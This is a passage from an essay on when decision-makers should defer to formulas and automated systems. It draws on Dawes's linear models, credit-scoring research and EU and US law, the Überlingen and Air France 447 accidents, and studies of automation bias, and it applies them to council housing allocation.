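The lens model defines match and predictability by the outcome, so without one, only consistency can be measured, for example by giving officers the same file twice. Consistency is still worth having, because applicants with identical needs should get identical treatment. But it can also make bad weights more harmful, as it did with the officer's belief about newcomers. If an officer's match were −0.3, perfect consistency would lower their accuracy from −0.17 to −0.21.

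Dawes did consider decisions without a measurable outcome. A university might want to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, though nobody can define a fulfilling career precisely and finding out who had one would take decades. The university still knows roughly which factors count in a student's favour, and Dawes saw no reason to go back to intuition when it could add those factors up. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people combine factors just as badly when there is no measurable outcome. That is plausible, since people's wavering presumably has the same causes in both cases, but the studies in the table could not test it.

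Dawes also made an argument about fairness that does not depend on outcomes. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, a housing officer who moves one family up the list after a phone call has probably not phoned the others.

Dawes's best example of a moral decision is the choice of a bullet for Denver's police. In 1974, the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping people from shooting back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated the values from the facts by having policymakers list what mattered to them (stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders) and ballistics experts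 rate each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The formula's top-scoring bullet, which everyone involved accepted, had more stopping power than the police's existing one and was less likely to injure people or endanger bystanders.

It was an excellent way to settle the argument, but the new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so anyone who cared about them would have preferred it whatever weights they used. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. Choosing among the eight was harder, because each gave up some safety for stopping power or the reverse. Choosing between the two housing applicants is hard for the same reason, since each has the stronger claim on some factors.

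Different weights tend to produce similar rankings, which is why Dawes's crude formulas worked so well. If two factors are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and a formula that counts the second one double produce totals with a correlation of 0.80. That is close enough for predicting the grades of a whole class. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the two formulas will rank about one in five pairs of applicants in opposite orders. The university could wait for the students' grades to see which formula was right more often. When the formulas are used to allocate flats, supporters of each would think the other put the wrong family first in about a fifth of comparisons, and this could happen even if they agreed on every fact about the applicants.

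## What credit scoring shows

Lenders use credit scores to predict who will repay a loan. They eventually learn which borrowers did repay, so they can check the scoring formula in a way that a housing council usually can't. But the score also affects applicants, who had no say in whether the lender should rely on it.

### From past loans to points

A lender takes loans it made a few years ago and labels each one good or bad. "Bad" usually means default, which the lender might define as falling three months behind on payments within the first year. A statistician compares what the lender knew about each borrower when it made the loan with how the loan turned out, to calculate how much each factor should count. Nobody has to choose a *w* the way the housing council did, because the weights come from the past loans.

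The applicant's total number of points corresponds to the odds of repayment. Suppose 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, so that 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and the odds double with every 20 points. Then 620 points means 60 to 1 and 640 means 120 to 1, while 580 means only 15 to 1. In general:

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20)

Each factor multiplies the odds, which is the same as adding or subtracting points. Here is an invented scorecard for a lender whose applicants all start at 580:

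| Factor | Effect on the odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | × 2 | +20 |
| Five years or more in the same job | × 1.5 | +12 |
| Credit cards close to their limits | ÷ 3 | −32 |

An applicant who fits all three descriptions finishes where they started, with 580 points and odds of 15 to 1. If they had paid down their cards, they would have 612 points and odds of about 45 to 1.

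These odds describe a group of similar people. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave similarly, according to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*. An applicant with 580 points might be certain to repay because a rich aunt has promised to cover the debt, but a scorecard that doesn't record such promises would still put their odds at 15 to 1.

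The weights also depend on which outcome the lender counts as good. Someone who repays by skipping meals counts as a good borrower on this scorecard, since the lender got its money back. A lender that cared about such hardship could label those loans bad, and the same statistical method would produce different weights.

### Where to draw the line

The lender still has to decide how many points are enough. If a good loan earns it 300 and a bad one loses it 6,000, it breaks even at odds of 20 good loans to one bad. Those odds correspond to a score of 600 + 20 × log₂(20 ÷ 30), or about 588 points. With a cut-off there, the lender turns down the applicant with 580.

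A lender that also considered how loans affect borrowers might set a different cutoff. Suppose, again using invented figures, that it values the benefit of a good loan to the borrower at 300 and the harm of a default to the borrower at 12,000.

| What the lender counts | Break-even odds | Cut-off | Applicant with 580 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own profit and loss | 6,000 ÷ 300 = 20 | 588 | Refusal |
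| Also the benefit to the borrower | 6,000 ÷ 600 = 10 | 568 | Loan |
| Also the harm of default to the borrower | 18,000 ÷ 600 = 30 | 600 | Refusal |

The odds for this applicant are 15 to 1 in every row. The formula predicts repayment, and the lender decides what to do about the prediction based on its values. The lender therefore defers to the formula only on the empirical question of how likely repayment is, though a loan officer who has to apply the cut-off may disagree with the values behind it.

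### A car lender adopts a score

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies an American company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. The average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. Interest rates averaged close to 30%, and fewer than 40% of the loans were repaid in full.

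Until June 2001, the company did not look at applicants' credit histories. Staff at each dealership asked about income, work and debts, often without writing down the answers, and every buyer had to make a down payment of at least $600. The company then began buying credit agency data to score each applicant. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for people with poor scores, and let people with good scores borrow more for better cars.

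Einav and colleagues compared loans from the year 2000 with loans from the first year of scoring. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000, but for different reasons in different groups:

- **High-risk applicants.** Almost one in four had previously bought a car, and scoring cut this by more than half. The share of buyers who defaulted fell from 70% to 62%, and profit per buyer rose by $1,205.
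- **Low-risk applicants.** About as many bought cars as before, but they bought more expensive ones. Their cars cost the company $431 more on average, and it charged them $1,125 more. Profit per buyer rose by $1,059.

Many of the high-risk people who no longer bought a car would probably have defaulted. If 24 in every 100 bought one before scoring and 12 afterwards, then, going by the default rates, about 9 of the 12 missing buyers would have defaulted and 3 would have repaid. This estimate is rough, because a larger down payment might itself make a borrower less likely to default. The 9 may have been better off without the loan, since defaulting could cost them both the car and their down payment, but the other 3 went without a car they would have paid for. Low-risk buyers got better cars, but the company took a bigger markup, so predicting their behaviour better also helped it make more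 money from them.

The study had no control group, and the economy weakened between the two years. Adjusting for local unemployment and house prices raised the estimated gains to $1,430 per low-risk buyer and $1,277 per high-risk buyer. The effects appeared at every dealership, so a local event such as a factory closing probably doesn't explain them.

The score used credit histories that staff had not had before, which is a more serious limitation for the question of who weighs factors better. Some of the gain must have come from this extra information, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of better weighing. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), the published version of the paper, gives a little more evidence about the staff's judgement. It reports that scoring narrowed the differences in profit between dealerships, as one would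 expect if some dealerships had been better than others at judging applicants and the score made up for some of the difference.

Even with all this information, the score could not reliably predict whether a particular borrower would repay. In its first year, 50.3% of borrowers in the safest third repaid in full, compared with 30.5% in the riskiest third. The company could make a lot of money from that difference, but about half the borrowers with good scores still did not repay in full.

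### When loan officers overrule the score

Many lenders let staff override a credit score, but it is hard to find out whether they should. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants who score 580, below the cut-off of 588. If the odds of repayment at that score are 15 to 1, about 6 of them should default. If only 2 or 3 do, and this keeps happening, the officers probably know something that the scorecard leaves out. But when officers refuse applicants who score 620, the lender never learns how many would have repaid, so an officer who refuses too many people can look prudent for years.

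Officers may also have their own reasons for approving a loan, which economists call an agency conflict. For example, an officer may earn a commission on every loan, whether or not the borrower repays it. Khoei cites research by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, who found that automation increased lenders' profits by reducing these conflicts and making it possible to process more complex applications. A machine may therefore outperform people partly because it has nothing to gain from a bad decision. That advantage has little to do with how many factors it can weigh. It should carry over to a housing office if officers there have favourites, but it would disappear if the software's vendor had an interest in who got the flats.

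Lenders still vary a great deal in how much they automate, and some leave most of their decisions to people. Khoei presents this as puzzling, given the benefits that other researchers have found.

### Whose applications the score gets wrong

A score can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used American score with their own machine-learning model of default. Both used the same kind of information, but the new model could account for complex interactions between factors. By its estimates, the standard score put 26% of people with the highest scores in the wrong risk category. The figure was 47% for people with the lowest scores and 70% for those with somewhat higher scores than that.

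The standard score was least accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, whose records tend to contain less useful data. The new model improved predictions most for these groups, and their standing rose as a result. The old formula's errors were unfair, and better weighing reduced them. This is stronger evidence for machine weighing than the car lender's profits, because the new model's advantage did not come from new information.

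*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared a simple formula, a logistic regression, with more complex models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. The simple formula put a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group at a disadvantage even though it did not use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, and the complex models widened the gap.

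| Model | Accuracy | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a model gives a better score to a randomly chosen person who repaid than to a randomly chosen person who defaulted, so random guessing would give 0.5. The approval ratio is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. A ratio of 0.67 means the group got 67 approvals for every 100 given to an equal number of other applicants.

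Some of the gap in approvals could reflect accurate predictions if the groups repay at different rates. To allow for this, Alcarva also compared only people who did repay. Under the simple formula, those in the marginalised group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved. For example, if 80 of every 100 reliable applicants from other groups got a loan, only about 63 or 64 of every 100 from this group would.

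Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first model to make this harder. The adjusted model was more accurate and more equal than the logistic regression. Another method, which gives some past loans more weight during training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only about 0.011. A lender that accepts a ratio of 0.58 therefore can't easily claim that accuracy requires it.

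Whether a more accurate model helps a disadvantaged group seems to depend on what the old one got wrong. The new model will help people whose records the old one scored wrongly, but it may also pick up patterns that correlate with ethnicity or poverty. A lender has to test for such patterns. It also has to decide which gap it most wants to close, because no formula can determine that from repayment data alone.

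Human judgement is biased too. Khoei also cites a study led by the economist Sabrina Howell, which found that automation reduced discrimination in credit decisions.

### Ten lenders, one score

An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The lenders make 1,000 wrongful refusals in total however they decide, but their methods affect how many of those refusals fall on the same people.

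| How the lenders decide | No refusals | One to nine refusals | Ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 349 people | 651 people | Almost certainly nobody |
| With their own scores, but half of each lender's errors come from a shared credit file | 553 people | 397 people | 50 people |
| With one shared score | 900 people | Nobody | 100 people |

If ten lenders each refuse one in ten applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse the same person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they share one score, it is one in ten. The shared score does spare more people from any refusal, 900 of every 1,000 compared with 349. But the people it rejects cannot get a loan from any of the ten lenders, whereas someone refused only once loses an afternoon and can still borrow elsewhere.

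The middle row is probably closer to real lending. Even lenders with their own formulas often buy data from the same few agencies, so an error in an agency's file can affect the same person's applications to several lenders. A single lender's error rate doesn't measure this. For the same reason, judging a program that fifty councils use by its results in one would be misleading. And a family that can apply to only one council has no second chance.

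A shared credit record can also help cause the defaults it is used to predict. Liberman, Pathania and Paravisini (2017) found that, for the average applicant, taking a high-cost loan caused an immediate and permanent fall in their credit score. Standard lenders then became less willing to lend to these borrowers, who defaulted more. Applicants who already had a poor credit reputation saw no such changes, which suggests that the loan did its damage by harming the borrower's reputation. If so, some people defaulted partly because lenders expected them to, and a statistician who later counted those defaults would conclude that the lenders had been right.

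### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied it to credit scores in two important cases. One of them, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a German consumer who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

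Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the central question as whether giving someone a score can itself be a decision. The Court, interpreting this part of the GDPR for the first time, held that it can. Under the ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract (Michalsons). The Court returned the case to a court in Wiesbaden to consider whether a German exemption allowed the practice.

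This closely resembles the example of the housing officer who signs off every top-ranked name without looking. Legally, heavy enough deference counts as delegation, even if a person formally makes the decision. Under the ruling, the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency that produces the score as well as on the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

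In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). She wanted to know how the check worked. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

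The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but does not have to hand over the algorithm. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, if the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, the applicant with 580 points could be told that lower card balances would have raised their score to 612.

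The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers and users will have duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Even then, a system on the market before that date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless, but most lenders are private companies. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system launched before the deadline could stay outside the rules indefinitely. The same would be true of a credit score. Lenders change their models fairly often, though, so much will depend on which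 changes count as significant.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for people whom the Dun & Bradstreet ruling covers. It could matter more where a person weighs the score alongside other factors and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. It is unclear whether the right has any effect yet. The general date for this part of the Act was August 2026, but the right depends on the high-risk classification, which does not apply until December 2027.

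In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them, and the regulations do not accept a low score as a reason in itself. If the lender relied on a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, generally no more than four.

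A short list of reasons is easier to use than a full scorecard, and the applicant with 580 points would learn from it that their card balances were the problem. But like a summary of three factors out of forty, it does not show how everything else added up. It also leaves out the value judgement behind the cut-off. The lender must explain why the score was low, but not why it set the cut-off at 588 when a lender with other priorities might have chosen 568.

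### The lender's risk and the applicant's

Enoch argued that people should defer to reduce their risk of wronging others. A lender that follows a score mainly reduces its own risk of losing money. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses 300, while the applicant may lose the car they need to get to work. Of these two losses, the cut-off of 588 reflects only the lender's.

At 580 points, 15 out of every 16 applicants (about 94%) would repay, but the lender refuses all 16 because it would lose 6,000 on the one who doesn't repay and earn only 4,500 from the other fifteen. This can happen even if the formula is perfectly accurate. Lenders' profits from scoring are therefore good evidence that scores help lenders, but much weaker evidence that applicants get the treatment they deserve.

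Credit scoring shows that justifying reliance on a formula requires checking its predictions against outcomes. If a lender makes 2,100 loans at odds of 20 to 1 that each will be repaid, about 100 should go bad. If 200 do, the lender knows that the score is wrong and can correct it. The check misses everyone the lender turned away, but the lender can partly fix this by approving a few applicants below the cut-off and seeing whether they repay.

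A council could check a prediction of eviction in much the same way, but it could not check its choice of *w* against any later event. Similarly, a lender's record of accurate predictions does not show that its cut-off is in the right place.

Credit scoring at least separates the prediction from the cut-off, so people can argue about one without redoing the other. Advice in words often combines them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to lend money to their brother might get the answer "no" without knowing whether it reflects a low chance of repayment or a low value placed on helping family. They could instead ask only how likely people in their brother's position are to repay, then decide for themselves how much risk to accept to help him.

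## What autopilots show

Airline pilots who rely on a machine can find out within seconds whether it was right, while a lender may wait a year to learn whether a credit score was. A mistake in flight can also kill everyone on board. Pilots have long had to decide when to trust a machine over their own judgement, and investigators have examined the failures in detail.

### Steering and advice

An autopilot keeps an aircraft to targets that the crew has chosen, such as an altitude, a heading and a speed. If the crew sets 36,000 feet and a gust lifts the aircraft to 36,050, the autopilot lowers the nose until the altimeter reads 36,000 again. The crew delegates the steering but still chooses where to go. The equivalent in the housing office would be software that applies the council's factors and weights and sends out the offers.

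An autopilot may disconnect when its sensor readings disagree or the aircraft gets into conditions the designers did not plan for. The crew must then fly by hand, sometimes with no warning.

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which mostly gives advice. It tracks nearby aircraft and first issues a traffic warning. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend". The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. A pilot who climbs on this advice without seeing the other aircraft is deferring to the machine.

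### Two crews and two advisers

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane carrying two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. They collided, and all 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

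One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, plus a late arrival on a second screen. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off the main telephone system and a visual radar alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

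| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic warning from TCAS |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both start descending |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
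| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The copilot who spoke up had no official duties on that flight. The BFU found the captain's decision understandable, since the controller had spoken urgently and mentioned other traffic. The captain may not have known that the Boeing's crew would get the opposite advice from their own system.

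The controller's instruction came late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other too. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

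Enoch's argument for deference compares one person with one adviser, so it leaves out the effect of other people's choices. At Überlingen, the safety of following TCAS or the controller depended on which one the other crew followed. TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, but its designers restricted this so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' trust. Among other conditions, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advice.

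### A rule to follow the machine

The rules of the time did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two disagreed. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, along with keeping a lookout. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the pilot Albright (2012) writes that American rules already put TCAS first, and he thinks it was unfair to blame the Russian crew. Two Japan Airlines planes carrying 677 people had nearly collided in very similar circumstances in January 2001.

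Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots should have to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the Civil Aviation Authority, now requires this in Britain. Pilots must follow the advice at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who hears that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

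This is close to a legally enforced form of preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own. Both crews need to act on the same plan, and there are also good reasons to trust TCAS over the people involved. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, controllers' radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, especially when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

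The rule also settles who is responsible for the result. Once a crew departs from its instructions to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft affected. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew has returned, or begun returning, to its cleared path. A council that told its officers to follow a ranking would need a similar rule, or an officer could take the blame for a decision that the council had forbidden them to change.

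People may not defer to a machine even when a rule requires it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of European radar data. It measured each aircraft's vertical speed 8 and 12 seconds after the advisory. One method compared that speed directly with the required speed, and the other allowed for the time a pilot needs to react and an aircraft needs to change course.

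| Method | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Under the second method, another 31.4% were moving the right way after 8 seconds but too slowly, so many of the pilots who fell short were not defying the system. The researchers did not study the reasons for the shortfall, and surprise or rusty technique may explain more of it than distrust. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre.

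Few moral decisions need this kind of coordination. When a housing officer rejects a ranking, that does not make a colleague's sound decision disastrous. The strongest reason for giving TCAS priority over pilots and controllers therefore does not apply to the housing office, though the weaker reason of consistency between officers does.

### When control comes back

Early on 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

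The BEA's *Final Report* (2012), from the French accident investigation bureau, describes how the crew's control inputs destabilised the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not connect the missing airspeed information with the procedure for dealing with it, and they recognised too late that they were leaving their flight path. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its "flight envelope", the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the disconnection. The descent into the sea took about four and a half minutes, AeroSafety World (2012) reports.

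According to investigators quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the airspeed problem was temporary. The autopilot had disconnected when its measurements became unreliable, which is better than continuing with bad ones. But the pilots had to take over with no preparation, at night, and without a reliable speed reading. AVweb adds that neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in flying it with doubtful airspeed readings.

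The copilots of Flight 447 had lost the autopilot's help and could not fly safely without it. The accident is sometimes taken as a warning against trusting machines too much, but they were not obeying bad advice from one. At Überlingen, one crew would have survived by deferring more to the machine. Neither accident is evidence against following a reliable system while it is working. Flight 447 does show that it is dangerous to make people responsible for the cases a system cannot handle if they have not been trained for those cases.

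Another problem with a housing formula is that it may never hand control back to a person. The autopilot disconnected because its speed readings disagreed, but a formula that adds up eight scores will give a total even for an applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw, and that total will look like any other. The council would have to build in a similar safeguard, such as sending a file to an officer whenever two records disagree about who lives at the address.

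### What fades without practice

Decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and taking over requires skills they have stopped practising, when the process is probably behaving strangely. The operator's role may therefore become more important as the system becomes more advanced.

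Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person watching it has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. An officer who disagrees with a ranking based on eighty columns has to decide whether to believe the ranking or their own judgement, but the council bought the software because it doubted that officers could weigh eighty columns.

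In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills fade. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

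Flight 447's crew did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the right procedure, which fits this pattern. But the copilots also handled the controls badly, and they may never have had the skills to hand-fly at that height. Casner's study included few pilots and did not follow them over time, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

If moral deskilling works the same way, housing officers might still score a file correctly after years of using the software. They would be more likely to lose track of how the whole case fits together or miss an error in an important record. Refresher courses on filling in the scoring sheet would then train the skill officers are least likely to have lost.

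### Following a faulty aid

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that, in a simulated flight task, people without an aid made fewer errors than people whose aid was very reliable but not perfect.

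*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same line of research, details an experiment with this design. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, it missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

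| Events | Average right, with the aid | Average right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two figures in its column from the total.)

When the aid failed, students who had it did far worse than those without it. They followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. But they got five more events right overall, because the aid helped so much in the 88 events where it worked. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed in about a fifth of events. Automation bias is a drawback of having an aid, but it does not mean that people are better off without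 one.

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people on their own, so a council that only required a second signature on each ranking might gain very little. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

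Professional pilots make both kinds of error too, even though they have more at stake than students in a laboratory. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may just be more likely to feel that way. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. This is worrying if officers are expected to explain afterwards why they followed a ranking, because an honest officer could describe a check that never happened.

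In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts and novices, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it, though Skitka's result suggests that training can at least reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey linked the related problem of complacency to competing demands on attention, so an officer with a full inbox is probably more at risk than one with a single file to read. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people may err with computer aids for several reasons, and more training will not address all of them. An officer might trust the software no more than it deserves and still miss the schooling column because the screen highlights three others.

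More recent studies in medicine have found the same pattern. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped but did not solve the problem. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced ones were right about 82% and 45% of the time.

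In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in a chatbot's advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the study shows that even trained doctors do worse when the advice contains errors, but not that they would have done better alone. A good system would also make mistakes in far fewer than half of the cases.

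### When a human check helps

The usual safeguard is to let a person override the machine, but that person can reject sound advice as well as correct mistakes. As the machine improves, more of the advice they could reject is sound.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 5 wrong. A seemingly careful checker reviews them all, catches half of the errors, and wrongly overrides 2% of the 995 sound decisions. On average, the check leaves 2.5 of the system's errors in place and adds 19.9 new ones, for a total of about 22 errors, compared with 5 without the checker.

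To do any good here, the checker must make fewer than 2.5 wrongful overrides in 995 sound cases, or about 0.25%. In general, if the system's error rate is *e*, the checker catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its sound decisions, the check reduces errors only when:

*f* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

The same checker would be very useful with a worse system:

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the checker misses | Wrongful overrides | Total after the check |
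|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |

With these figures, the check reduces errors only when the system gets more than about 38 cases in 1,000 wrong. As the software improves, a council's check may therefore begin to cause more mistakes than it prevents. The checker may also get worse at recognising errors for lack of practice. At 5 errors per 1,000 cases, an officer who reviews 20 files a day would see one about every ten working days.

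A check can still be worth having if the system's errors do much more harm than the checker's. If one system error does as much harm as eight wrongful overrides, catching 2.5 system errors makes up for the 19.9 wrongful overrides (2.5 × 8 = 20).

Checking fewer cases is usually better. Suppose a warning picks out 50 of the 1,000 files, including 4 of the 5 errors. The same officer, looking only at those files, would catch 2 errors and wrongly override about 1 of the 46 sound decisions, so the total number of errors would fall from 5 to about 4. Most of Lange's conditions for withholding deference, such as an applicant unlike those in the tests or a fact the system could not have considered, could serve as such warnings.

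The council could also require two officers to agree before overriding. If they judged independently, they would catch only a quarter of the errors but wrongly override just 0.04% of the sound decisions, which again leaves about 4 errors. But officers who share an office and a screen are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

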